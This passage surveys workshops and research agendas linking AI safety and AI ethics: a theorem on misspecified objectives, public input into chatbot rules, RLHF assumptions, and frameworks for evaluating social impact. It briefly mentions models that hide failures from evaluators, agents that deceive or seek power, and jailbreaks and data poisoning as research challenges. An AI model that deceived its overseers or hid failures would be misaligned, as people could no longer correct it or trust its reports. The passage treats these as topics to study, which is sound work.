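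Audience members objected that neither community is uniform. They also pointed out that safety researchers, whom outsiders associate with distant catastrophes, were thinking more about the next five to ten years because of rapid progress. Both points are compatible with Ahmed's account, since people can share forums and funders while disagreeing about what matters. Ahmed suggested that FATE researchers could learn from how well the safety community organises itself.

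The study is less useful for comparing the two communities because, as Ahmed and colleagues say in the published version, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they do not explore the AI ethics community in depth. They therefore cannot show which of the four activities are unique to safety, and FATE researchers have built venues and careers too. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, which Hendrix (2024) discussed with its editors in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed has since widened the question. A 2025 talk was announced on how speculation about artificial general intelligence became something that policymakers and the media treat as inevitable (UC Santa Cruz, 2025), though explaining why that belief spread would not show whether it is true.

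### A theorem about leaving people out

A close-knit community can easily overlook outsiders. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT used a mathematical result about incomplete goals to argue that this is dangerous by AI safety's own standards.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a person who cares about $L$ features of the world, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and a powerful optimiser that measures only some of them. The person's true utility $U(s)$ rises with every feature. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and $C$ rises with every feature because increasing any feature uses resources. Each feature has a lowest possible value. The optimiser maximises a proxy score that depends only on the measured features.

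They proved that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every unmeasured feature will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a measured feature, and improve its score, so it would not yet have settled.

Hadfield-Menell proposed reading the features as belonging to different people. Suppose that three people hold 4 units each of a fixed total of 12, and that each person's welfare is the square root of their units. An optimiser that counts only the first two people will take everything from the third:

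| | Units held | Optimiser's measure | True total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 4, 4 | $2\sqrt{4} = 4$ | $3\sqrt{4} = 6$ |
| After | 6, 6, 0 | $2\sqrt{6} \approx 4.9$ | $2\sqrt{6} + 0 \approx 4.9$ |

The third person does not just miss out on the benefits, but ends up worse off than if nobody had built the optimiser.

In this example the damage is limited because nobody's welfare can fall below zero. Valenzuela and Harding report a stronger conclusion, that optimising the proxy eventually makes things arbitrarily bad, which requires two further conditions. First, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach that level must form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one unmeasured feature must be able to fall far enough to do the damage. For instance,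 if welfare were the logarithm of a person's units, total welfare would fall from about 4.2 to about −3.3 by the time the third person was down to a thousandth of a unit, and it could keep falling without limit.

Some audience members doubted that the formal details apply to real systems, and suggested that the conclusion might not follow if the features are not independent. The model lets the optimiser lower any feature separately and use the freed resources to raise the others, but people's interests are often tied together. For example, a water company that tracks complaints from only half of a street still has to clean the water for the other half. Leaving someone out of the measure may do them no harm when people share a service like this, but the model is more realistic when they compete for something limited, such as jobs or priority in a recommender system.

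Even if the theorem applies, it is an awkward argument for inclusion, because adding a fourth person to the optimiser's measure protects only that person, and no real system measures everything that everyone cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had two other remedies in mind. One is to keep revising the goal as its effects become visible. The other is to stop the optimiser from changing anything it does not measure, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their paper among proposals for limiting how hard a system optimises.

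The two remedies work well together. Suppose the optimiser has already reached 6, 6 and 0. Its operators tell it to count only the worst-off person and one of the better-off people, and to leave the third person's units alone. It moves to 3, 6 and 3. When they repeat the instruction, it moves to 4.5, 4.5 and 3, and further repetitions bring it closer and closer to 4, 4 and 4. The measure never covers more than two people, but total welfare rises back towards its maximum of 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that such a procedure reaches the best possible state, given some assumptions about the shapes of $U$ and $C$. The operators must know who is worst off, which in practice means hearing from the people the system affects.

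Valenzuela and Harding also treat the argument as a reason to broaden the AI safety community. The theorem concerns only what an objective covers, and a narrow group of researchers could in principle write one that covers everyone. The argument therefore also needs evidence that such groups overlook what other people want, and two projects by AI companies provided some.

### Asking communities for rules

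Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind presented STELA, a way of drawing up rules for chatbots from discussions with people whom developers seldom consult. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, describe four steps:

1. **Examples.** Four experts listed themes in hateful speech, each for one group: women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asians in the United States. The researchers had one chatbot provoke another on these themes and chose conversations that were neither harmless nor grossly offensive.
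2. **Discussion.** A total of 44 people from these groups joined eight focus groups of 90 minutes each. They rated each conversation beforehand, discussed it, and rated it again.
3. **Rules.** Two researchers turned the comments into rules. When someone found an answer judgmental and mean, for example, they wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgmental. Merging similar rules left 38.
4. **Review.** Experts checked that the rules matched what participants had said.

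Valenzuela and Harding describe the focus groups as in-person, but the groups met by video. They also cite human rights experts as an example of the reviewers. There was a separate review against human rights and legal standards, but the researchers left its suggestions out of the final rules because that review was not meant to reflect participants' wishes.

Bergman and colleagues then sorted these rules, along with rules three developers had written for their own models, into ten categories. The table gives percentages for five of these categories. A rule could count in more than one category.

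| Type of rule | STELA | Claude (Anthropic) | Sparrow (DeepMind) | Llama 2 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 10.6 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Be impartial | 21.3 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Be helpful | 19.1 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Be factual | 10.6 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Respect rights | 0 | 11.0 | 0 | 13.3 |

Participants wanted chatbots to give sources and context and to acknowledge uncertainty. In one conversation, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry ruled out a scholarship. A participant thought the chatbot should have said it could not tell whether the engineer was eligible, and should have referred them to someone who could.

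The comparison suggests that developers had neglected impartiality. It is weaker evidence of what participants did not care about. Only Anthropic's rules mentioned existential risk, but the researchers had shown participants conversations about stereotypes, and people are unlikely to propose rules about a danger that nobody has raised. Bergman and colleagues acknowledged that participants neither wrote the rules nor had to agree on them. The study did not test whether a model trained on the rules would cause less harm. Other researchers have still taken up the method. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which tests health chatbots with the help of the communities that would use them, cites STELA as an example of a community-centred approach.

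### A constitution by public vote

Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a larger-scale project that Anthropic ran with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. It used Constitutional AI, a method related to RLHF in which a language model, instead of a person, uses a written list of principles to compare answers. Anthropic's researchers had written the company's list, but Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public for another in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

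The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, though they could not balance the sample by race. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after voting on 30. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and unusable statements, leaving 275.

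Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, with one group nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score was the product of the share who agreed in each group:

$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B}, s)$$

Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one would have the support of about 80% of all participants, but it would fail with a score of $0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475$. Even if one group agreed unanimously, a statement needed the support of at least 72.3% of the other.

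About half the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more stress on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
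| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public model was also less biased on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. Ganguli said these differences were fairly small. The gap in harmlessness was only just statistically significant. It probably favours Anthropic's constitution, but the direction is uncertain because Huang and colleagues call the measure "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table.

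The experiment shows that developers can use public input without making a model less capable. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed the public's principles, so the experiment does not show that it did. More than a year later, *C3AI* (2025) still described whether such models follow particular principles as an open question.

### Objections about legitimacy and consensus

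The audience questioned whether a study by a leading AI developer could make a chatbot's rules legitimate, particularly when the developer's own researchers had written up the rules. Marchal and Gabriel acknowledged the concern about whether private companies should lead democratic projects at all. Some participants wondered whether advocacy groups had to be present. The speakers valued what such groups know from experience but noted the limits of that knowledge. Other participants questioned the choice of communities, asking, for example, whether "white working class" should have been one of them.

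Anthropic's project was open to similar objections. Its researchers decided which statements were usable and where to set the cut-off, although they published the data so that others could check. In both projects, the company could still decide what to do with the results. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues call for deliberative processes with real power over decisions, to avoid "democracy washing". *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes public input as a way to make a constitution the judgment of the wider community instead of a few engineers. That description seems too generous unless the community can also hold the company to the constitution.

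Other people at Ganguli's talk worried that keeping only widely accepted rules would favour majority views. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the same complaint, calling the process a kind of majority rule. The complaint is only partly fair, since the scoring let the smaller group block a statement that most participants supported, though that group could not get a statement adopted against the larger group's wishes. The groups were also based on voting patterns, so people with an unusual need could be outvoted in both. The principle about disability passed because most participants without disabilities also supported it.

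One audience member feared that seeking consensus would reinforce the model's "liberal bias", and Ganguli welcomed the criticism. In the published results, the public model, whose constitution came from a representative sample, did not move measurably to the left or right. Its answers to opinion polls were two to three percentage points less representative of every American political group, probably because it declined to answer more often.

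The audience also asked whether people who disagree should have separate constitutions and models, and how the method could extend to other countries and languages. Ganguli noted that the models learn mostly from English text. Someone else pointed out that citizens can challenge a real constitution through the courts or by civil disobedience, and wanted people to have ways to respond during and after training. This suggestion is similar to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of revising a goal as its effects appear.

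Marie-Therese Png of Oxford had a more basic objection to limiting inclusion to one country. AI hardware depends on international supply chains, and developers use cheap labour from the Global South, where people have little say in how the systems are assessed. Png wanted them to share in design and governance, but warned that they could be included while the exploitation continued. In discussion, participants noted that a say should not depend on being a current user, since a technology can affect people who do not yet have access to it. The same criticism could be made of Anthropic's screening question.

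### Is tuning a model too late?

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI questioned the methods these projects relied on. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traced RLHF back through economics, psychology and control engineering. It separated RLHF's "assumptions", which have some basis in academic theory, from its "presumptions", which are implicit in how practitioners usually work.

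One assumption is that numbers can represent any preference, and another is that a higher reward means better behaviour. The second is reasonable in control engineering, where the goal may be to use as little energy as possible, but a conversation has no goal as clear as that. Three of the presumptions are that choices between pairs of answers adequately represent human values, that it does not matter if people's preferences change with time and context, and that a single model can combine the preferences of many people. In a paper at SoLaR a month later, Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what can go wrong with the last of these.

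Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, whose biases it may inherit, but practitioners also presume that it contains only the preferences in its training data. Outsiders could rarely check, because companies kept their reward models private. Lambert and colleagues pointed out that anyone can look for weaknesses in a public chatbot, but not in the hidden reward model used to train it, which the company may use again. They proposed giving reward models harmful and neutral texts to score, and searching for strings that receive unexpectedly high or low scores.

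They ran no experiments, so their paper shows that developers had not justified these assumptions but does not measure how much harm the assumptions do. At Stanford, people asked what "preference" means in RLHF. *Positive Alignment* quotes a later answer, that the method aligns a model with standards that suit the context, not with anyone's preferences. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech made a related proposal at the workshop, that systems should follow the norms of the communities that use them and learn these norms partly from stories, which show people behaving well or badly in particular situations. The audience asked who within a community decides its norms. Riedl conceded that there was no technical solution yet for including the norms of minorities.

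Many participants felt that RLHF comes too late in a model's development. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, a short summary of the workshop from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, reports their concern that including more people at this stage may not remove biases from the original training. If so, STELA and Collective Constitutional AI could improve a chatbot's surface behavior without fixing deeper faults. Huang and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, since their two models differed only in the later training and one was less biased across the benchmark. But a single benchmark covers only some kinds of bias, and public input at this stage cannot change whose writing a company collected or how it treated the people who labelled it.

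### Starting from the harm

Shalaleh Rismani of Mila proposed borrowing System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from engineers who study accidents. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, safety engineers have long treated people and technology as one system. In STPA, analysts start with the losses that people want to prevent. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out scenarios in which these could lead to a loss.

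For the Danish job portal that ranks candidates for recruiters, one loss would be that suitable women never hear about a vacancy. The model controls the order of the list, and recruiters control whom they contact. Recruiters who were short of time might contact only the people at the top of a skewed list, which would be an unsafe action. The company could then change the model, or require recruiters to run their own search as well. It would find only the first option if it audited the model alone. Analysts can repeat the exercise when the model or the recruiters' routine changes.

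When someone asked whether STPA could deal with deliberate harm, Rismani thought that a security framework would usually suit this better, although STPA can treat some attacks as failures of control. STPA also requires that people have some control over the system and already know which losses they care about. That is a serious limitation for chatbots, since users can ask almost anything and get almost any answer. STPA doesn't protect against losses that nobody lists, which is similar to the problem with the optimiser in Hadfield-Menell's argument. STPA and STELA could help each other, with focus groups like STELA's identifying the losses for engineers to analyse.

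Tegan Maharaj of the University of Toronto wanted to use simulation to find overlooked risks. Maharaj gave the example of a COVID-19 model in which researchers simulated how people interact and compared contact-tracing rules. Participants thought such models could be useful but warned against putting concepts into mathematical form too early. Their example was intersectionality, the idea that a combination of disadvantages can affect someone differently from each one alone. They said researchers' mathematical versions of this idea are often too simple to capture the harm.

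Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face presented a framework for evaluating social impact. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford then argued that the public cannot intervene at the right point unless it knows how companies develop their models. He had helped rate developers on 100 indicators of transparency, and no developer disclosed the effects of its main model once people were using it. Most of the workshop's proposals also depended on this information, because nobody can revise a goal in light of its effects without knowing what they are.

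### Later events

The McCoy Center's summary mentions that Lazar and other participants were already planning a series of related events, but doesn't name the events. Several later meetings fit this description, though their organisers don't present them as part of a series.

The event closest in subject to the Stanford workshop was a June 2024 session at FAccT, listed in the programme as "What is Sociotechnical AI Safety? What Do We Want It To Be?" Andrew Smart, Renee Shelby, Jacob Metcalf and others ran it. MINT Lab reports that they wanted to broaden the discussion beyond alignment and existential risk by drawing on safety engineering and studies of labour. The session was held at FATE's main conference, whereas the Stanford workshop had invited both groups to a neutral venue.

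On 30 September and 1 October, apparently also in 2024, MINT Lab helped organise a workshop convened by Imbue, a San Francisco AI company. It examined how language model agents might affect society, from the standpoint of classical liberalism. On 14 December, the same day as the second SoLaR, Lazar gave a keynote at a NeurIPS workshop on pluralistic alignment.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) continued the discussion of terms. They considered the simple view that any research project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would make most FATE research safety research. They found this view appealing but argued that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

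Lazar's MINT Lab received US$480,000 for sociotechnical AI safety from the Survival and Flourishing donor-advised fund. In *MINT Lab Secures Grant for Sociotechnical AI Safety Research*, Stone defines the subject as combining several disciplines with technical research on direct risks from AI systems that operate without immediate human supervision. This definition is narrower than the Stanford agenda. It would cover an autonomous agent that discriminates against job applicants, but probably not a ranking tool whose recommendations a recruiter checks. By 2026, Lazar was also a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and MINT Lab described its main concern as preserving liberal democratic values through the transition to powerful AI.

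## What shared research agendas did organisers and participants write?

Six SoLaR organisers helped write *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long research agenda by Anwar, Saparov and colleagues. The workshop did not issue the agenda, but cited it in the 2025 call as an example of the safety and alignment work the organisers wanted.

The main agenda on social harm, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023), came out of workshops its authors held to develop it. It sets out a framework for measuring how AI systems affect people, and Solaiman presented it at Stanford that November. Most of the same people then ran *Evaluating Evaluations*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop, and founded a research coalition. The coalition's programme is the closest thing to an agenda that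 a workshop issued.

The two agendas have no authors in common, but Sara Hooker, who worked on the framework and moderated SoLaR's 2023 panel, commented on a draft of the other agenda.

### Eighteen challenges for language model researchers

*Foundational Challenges* has 42 authors. Usman Anwar led the work and David Krueger is the last author. The other SoLaR organisers among the authors are Alan Chan, Jakob Foerster, Abulhair Saparov and Yejin Choi. Saparov and Choi joined SoLaR's team only for the second workshop, so they may have worked on the agenda first. Choi and another author, Anton Korinek, had spoken at the first SoLaR. Tegan Maharaj, who spoke at Stanford, had an advisory role.

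Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for junior researchers and newcomers. They posed 214 numbered questions, each meant to be about enough work for a dissertation. They were partly responding to a feeling among academics that important work on language models now required more money than universities had.

| Group | Challenges | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | 7 | Learning from examples in a prompt; capabilities; effects of scale; reasoning; agents; groups of agents; trade-offs between safety and performance |
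| Development and deployment methods | 6 | Pretraining; fine-tuning; evaluation; interpretability; jailbreaks and similar attacks; poisoned training data |
| Sociotechnical challenges | 5 | Whose values to encode; malicious use; trustworthiness; economic disruption; governance |

The sociotechnical group has 83 of the 214 questions, a larger share than it has of the challenges. But governance accounts for 34 of them, and trustworthiness, the challenge that includes bias, accounts for only seven.

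### A technical challenge: evaluations that mislead

Evaluations can understate what a model can do, because results depend on how the tester words the prompt and which tools the model has. Anwar and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 53.9% to 84.3% with a special prompting method and the ability to run code.

Evaluations can also overstate a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data. In another study they cite, GPT-4 did better on popular programming and mathematics problems than on obscure ones, but only if the problems predated its training cutoff. Test questions are hard to keep out of training data because people copy them around the internet. When one researcher blocked the original web sources of a well-known test, contamination fell by only 1.5%. Most detection methods look for exact copies, so they would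 miss a paraphrase or a translation.

Safety training also makes test scores harder to interpret. Developers train models not to misbehave in simple, familiar situations, so a good score may show only that the developer expected the test. For instance, ChatGPT showed little stereotyping in simple tests but much more when researchers gave it a persona or had it write reference letters.

The agenda has 13 research questions on evaluation. Some are narrow enough to start on immediately, such as how to detect reworded test questions. A doctoral student could put reworded questions into a small model's training data and see whether a proposed method finds them. Other research questions are much harder, such as how to uncover failures that a model has learned to hide, or how people can supervise work they cannot judge themselves.

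Two of the questions continue work from the first SoLaR workshop. Anwar and colleagues wanted a better account of how people choose between answers than the Bradley–Terry model, whose faults Siththaranjan and colleagues had analysed at that workshop. Anwar and colleagues also asked how to find the blind spots that result from testing mostly in English, and cited the workshop's best paper, on GPT-4's weaker safety training in other languages.

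### A sociotechnical challenge: whose values to encode

In the technical parts of their agenda, Anwar and colleagues treat a system as aligned if it tries to do what its developer intends. They drop this assumption when they turn to values, and ask what a model should value and who should decide.

Developers often want a model to be helpful, harmless and honest. People understand these words differently, and the aims can conflict, since a helpful answer may carry some risk. Anwar and colleagues also found little work that justifies choosing these three values over others, such as cooperativeness or respect for human rights. They ask researchers to provide that justification and to say whether the choice of values should depend on how a model is used. A medical assistant, for example, may need different values from a classroom assistant.

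The most distinctive idea from Anwar and colleagues is that developers may already be choosing values for their models based on convenience. Hooker had used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware. Anwar and colleagues suspected that values could win in a similar way, because they are easy to measure. Developers have tended to concentrate on helpfulness and harmlessness, which are less expensive to evaluate than honesty. RLHF may be popular partly because a choice between two answers is easier to collect than an expert's demonstration. Profit could also influence which methods win, because companies whose methods make money quickly can hire more people and buy more computing power.

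These examples don't show how strong the effects are. Anwar and colleagues ask researchers to measure them, and to look for workable proxies for values that nobody can yet encode directly. They also ask how to tell whether a model understands a value or only imitates people who hold it.

The last question in this group is whether "value alignment" is the right goal. Some people could still use a model with admirable values to exercise power over others. Better training would not prevent that, because the problem is who controls the model.

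### A sociotechnical challenge: work and inequality

The challenge on economic disruption draws heavily on the research of Korinek, an economist. Anwar and colleagues distinguish three dangers for workers' incomes. People may lose jobs faster than they can find new ones. Workers may receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. If machines can eventually do nearly every task, wages would fall to the cost of using a machine instead.

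The second danger is a contest between two forces, because AI may increase total output while reducing workers' share of it:

$$\text{total pay} = \text{workers' share} \times \text{total output}$$

If output rises from 100 to 150 and workers' share falls from 60% to 36%, their total pay falls from 60 to 54, although the economy has grown by half. With a share of 45%, their pay would have risen to 67.5. Workers therefore cannot tell from growth forecasts alone whether they will be better off.

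Anwar and colleagues ask which occupations are most at risk, how displaced workers can move to other jobs, and how developers could assess in advance whether a system will support workers or replace them. Their example is a call centre, where one system might advise the staff and another might replace them. The assessment is difficult because a general-purpose model could advise staff at first and later become capable enough to replace them. Economists and sociologists would have to provide much of the evidence, for instance by interviewing workers who adopted the technology early.

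Skilled employees can sometimes obstruct uses of technology that they consider wrong, as technology workers did when they protested against Project Maven, an American military AI programme. They may lose that leverage if AI does more of their work, so even a safety researcher who cares only about preventing the misuse of powerful systems has a reason to study employment.

### Does the sociotechnical part shape the technical part?

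The agenda mostly keeps sociotechnical problems separate from technical ones, as Anwar and colleagues partly concede. They call 13 of the 18 challenges fully technical, and say that a separate sociotechnical section makes the agenda easier to navigate but oversimplifies how closely the problems are connected. They also tell technical researchers they can pick the sections that suit them and read the challenges in any order, so an engineer could follow this advice without ever reading about values or work.

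The definitions help keep the parts separate. If alignment means following the developer's intentions, a researcher can try to improve fine-tuning without settling whose intentions matter. Philosophers' conclusions about values would not change how the researcher measures success.

In most of the connections, a technical problem makes a social one harder to solve. Regulators cannot rely on audits if evaluations are unreliable, for example, and nobody can check a model's values with a test whose results depend on the wording of the prompt. Fewer connections run the other way, although the discussion of supervision refers to the dispute over values, and the discussion of human evaluators refers to the rights of data workers.

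Anwar and colleagues describe a more integrated agenda, in which social questions would be "spread throughout every aspect of work on LLMs". In the evaluation challenge, this could mean deciding whom a test should protect before looking for the best prompt. Solaiman and colleagues had started much closer to the question of whom to protect.

### Measuring a system and measuring society

Solaiman and colleagues began with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. The experts discussed possible impacts at one workshop, and at another they examined whether those impacts could be measured. Participants could choose to become authors. Thirty more researchers worked on the framework in a session at FAccT in 2023, and a group of thirty reviewed the literature over the following year. The authors also include Su Lin Blodgett, who helped organise the first SoLaR, and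 Marie-Therese Png, who spoke at Stanford.

The framework covers text, images, audio and video. It separates what people can measure in a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen a use for it, from what they can measure only among people and in society. The base system has seven categories:

| Category | One way to measure it | What the measurement can miss |
|---|---|---|
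| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Test which traits a model associates with a group | Relevant groups differ between cultures |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Compare answers with surveys of values | Differences within a country |
| Disparate performance | Compare accuracy between groups or languages | Small groups with little data |
| Environmental costs and carbon emissions | Estimate the energy used in training | Manufacturing and supply chains |
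| Privacy and data protection | Try to extract memorised training data | Whether sharing the information was appropriate in context |
| Financial costs | Add up the price of computing | Hidden costs and human labour |
| Data and content moderation labour | Compare working conditions with published standards | Work that companies outsource and do not document |

Small groups become a severe problem when evaluators look at combinations of characteristics. Five characteristics with four values each produce $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. A test with 5,000 examples would have fewer than five per combination on average, too few for a reliable comparison. Testing one characteristic at a time is easier but can miss a harm that affects only people with a particular combination.

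The other half of the framework has five categories: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. The framework links each technical category to at least one of these. For instance, a model's accuracy in different languages is a property of the base system, but whether speakers of a neglected language lose access to medical advice depends on where a health service uses the model and what else it offers.

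Solaiman and colleagues say less about how to measure these social effects. They suggest repeating surveys of public trust over time, tracking wages and unemployment, and studying who can obtain computing power, but they acknowledge that few case studies exist. They also recommend giving every category equal importance. This protects categories that developers might prefer to ignore, but it does not help an auditor who can study only two of the seven.

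### What a carbon estimate leaves out

Environmental cost appears in both halves of the framework, and the two entries show why Solaiman and colleagues wanted the split. An evaluator can estimate the emissions from training with a simple calculation:

$$\text{emissions} = \text{energy used} \times \text{emissions per unit of energy}$$

Suppose training a model takes 1,000 megawatt-hours and the local grid emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Training would then emit an estimated 400 tonnes. On a grid that emits 0.05 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it would emit 50. Software such as CodeCarbon and Carbontracker helps researchers make these estimates.

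The lower figure is a real improvement, but it excludes emissions from making the chips, which would be the same in either place. It also excludes emissions from using the model after release. If people send the model 100 million requests a day and each takes half a watt-hour, they use 50 megawatt-hours a day, and after 20 days they have used as much energy as the developer did in training. Solaiman and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on which of these emissions to count in an AI system's footprint, so two companies can publish figures that are not comparable.

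Even a complete carbon total would not show who bears the other harms. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the burdens of mining and data centres' water use, among others, fall disproportionately on the Global South. Location matters more for water use, which does more harm in dry regions, than for carbon dioxide, which has much the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), a related framework that both agendas cite, Google DeepMind researchers similarly argued that detailed local evaluation can reveal effects such as those of data centres that draw cooling water from nearby sources.

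Solaiman and colleagues wanted developers to account for emissions over a system's whole life, including indirect emissions they do not control. Their suggested remedies included energy-efficient default settings, public efficiency rankings, and competition rules to stop chip companies from tying customers to wasteful combinations of hardware and software.

### The workshop on evaluating evaluations

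The next workshop was about the weaknesses that the framework had exposed in many existing tests. EvalEval's *Evaluating Evaluations* (2024) gives the workshop's date as 15 December 2024, the day after the second SoLaR at the same conference. EvalEval is the organisers' short name for the workshop and their later coalition. Avijit Ghosh, Solaiman and Talat led a team of ten, all of whom except Lucie-Aimée Kaffee had worked on the framework. EvalEval also lists 22 other contributors, nearly all of whom co-wrote the framework.

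In EvalEval's *Call for Tiny Papers* (2024), the organisers asked for short research papers and for "provocations", which challenge conventional wisdom about measuring social impact. Submissions were limited to two pages, compared with five at SoLaR. Two pages is enough to explain why a popular test is flawed, but hardly enough to develop and try out a better one. Discussion of a paper's limitations did not count towards the limit.

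The call covered all seven technical categories and invited authors to criticise "the theoretical basis of existing evaluations". It distinguished problems of conceptualisation (deciding what a term means) from problems of operationalisation (making that meaning measurable). For example, to test whether a model discriminates against women when it recommends job applicants, an evaluator first has to choose a meaning of fairness, such as demographic parity or equalised odds, and then choose the CVs, names and questions. Using more CVs may improve the measurement, but it cannot show that the evaluator chose the right meaning of fairness.

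Wallach, Desai and colleagues, again including Blodgett, developed this criticism into a general argument in *Position* (2025). They argued that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem, and that machine learning researchers should learn from fields that have long had to measure abstract concepts. Separating the meaning of a concept from the test also lets more people take part, since someone who has experienced discrimination can object to a definition of it without knowing how to build a benchmark.

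The workshop's call did not mention alignment or loss of control, so it was aimed only at people who study social impact. Its central question still applies to safety research, because "deception" and "power-seeking" are also abstract concepts, and a test for either can measure the wrong thing.

### How the two agendas differ

Anwar and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to contribute to "unplanned, undesirable harms", but they do not define harm. Solaiman and colleagues concentrate on measurable harmful effects that researchers have already documented or that follow directly from current and emerging methods. Both groups thus set aside the more speculative dangers, though Anwar and colleagues include agents that deceive people or seek power.

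The larger difference is whether something has to go wrong for a harm to count. Solaiman and colleagues count carbon emissions and poor working conditions as harms even when a model works as its developer planned. In the technical parts of *Foundational Challenges*, the problem is usually that a model misbehaves or an attacker exploits it. The sociotechnical part goes beyond the paper's own definition of safety by including deliberate acts, such as a company replacing its staff or a criminal misusing a model. But none of the 18 challenges is about environmental damage.

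Both agendas discuss the people who label data. Anwar and colleagues first treat them as a source of error, because biased or hurried workers produce bad evaluations and some use language models to do the job for them. They suggest better incentives, and raise workers' rights only later, in a question about governance. Solaiman and colleagues begin with the workers' pay and conditions, and ask whether people who have to look at violent material get breaks and psychological support. A company might raise pay either to get better labels or to treat workers well, but only the second aim would lead it to offer counselling to someone whose labels were already accurate.

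Both groups say that affected people should help to define harm. Solaiman and colleagues want marginalised communities to help define privacy, for example, and reject the idea that a model can be culturally neutral. Anwar and colleagues warn that a small and privileged group of developers could impose its values on everyone else, and that companies may consult the public only for show. Yet experts chose the categories in both agendas, and neither group held discussions with members of the public like STELA's. Each author list includes only one institution outside Europe and North America: Peking University for *Foundational Challenges*, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi for the framework.

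The two groups also want different evidence. Anwar and colleagues doubt that testing a model's behaviour will ever be enough, and contrast language models with bridges and aircraft, which engineers can trust because they understand the physics. They therefore want to know why a model behaves as it does. Solaiman and colleagues put more weight on what happens outside the model, and ask for surveys, labour records, energy data and the views of affected people. The two kinds of evidence complement each other. Knowing how a network stores a stereotype would help a developer remove it, but would not show whether anyone had lost a job because an employer used the model.

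Anwar and colleagues describe their agenda as a call to action for researchers in machine learning and related fields. Even on law, they mostly call for more research. Solaiman and colleagues addressed developers, auditors and policymakers, and proposed measures that some of them could adopt, such as grants of computing power for poorer organisations. They also discussed a tax on automation and its drawbacks. Their proposals are easier to act on, but depend more than research questions do on institutions that may not want to cooperate. For example, only a company or its contractor knows what it pays its content moderators.

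### What later researchers took up

After the NeurIPS workshop, the organisers announced the Broader Impact Coalition. EvalEval's *Next Steps* set out their plans for research papers, another event, openly available evaluations in neglected areas such as audio and video, and "impact cards" that would summarise a system's social effects. They had shown a prototype card at the workshop. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI now host the coalition, according to EvalEval.

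Its later projects deal mainly with how people record and report evaluations. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes "Every Eval Ever", a standard format and growing dataset for results that are otherwise scattered and hard to combine. EvalEval's *Introducing Evaluation Cards* presents a project meant to help readers interpret such results. Both address the framework's complaint that evaluators document their work inconsistently. Neither establishes whether a test measures the right thing, and a database could make a bad test look more authoritative by listing hundreds of scores for it.

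Solaiman, Talat and colleagues published the framework as a chapter, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems*, in an Oxford University Press handbook in December 2025.

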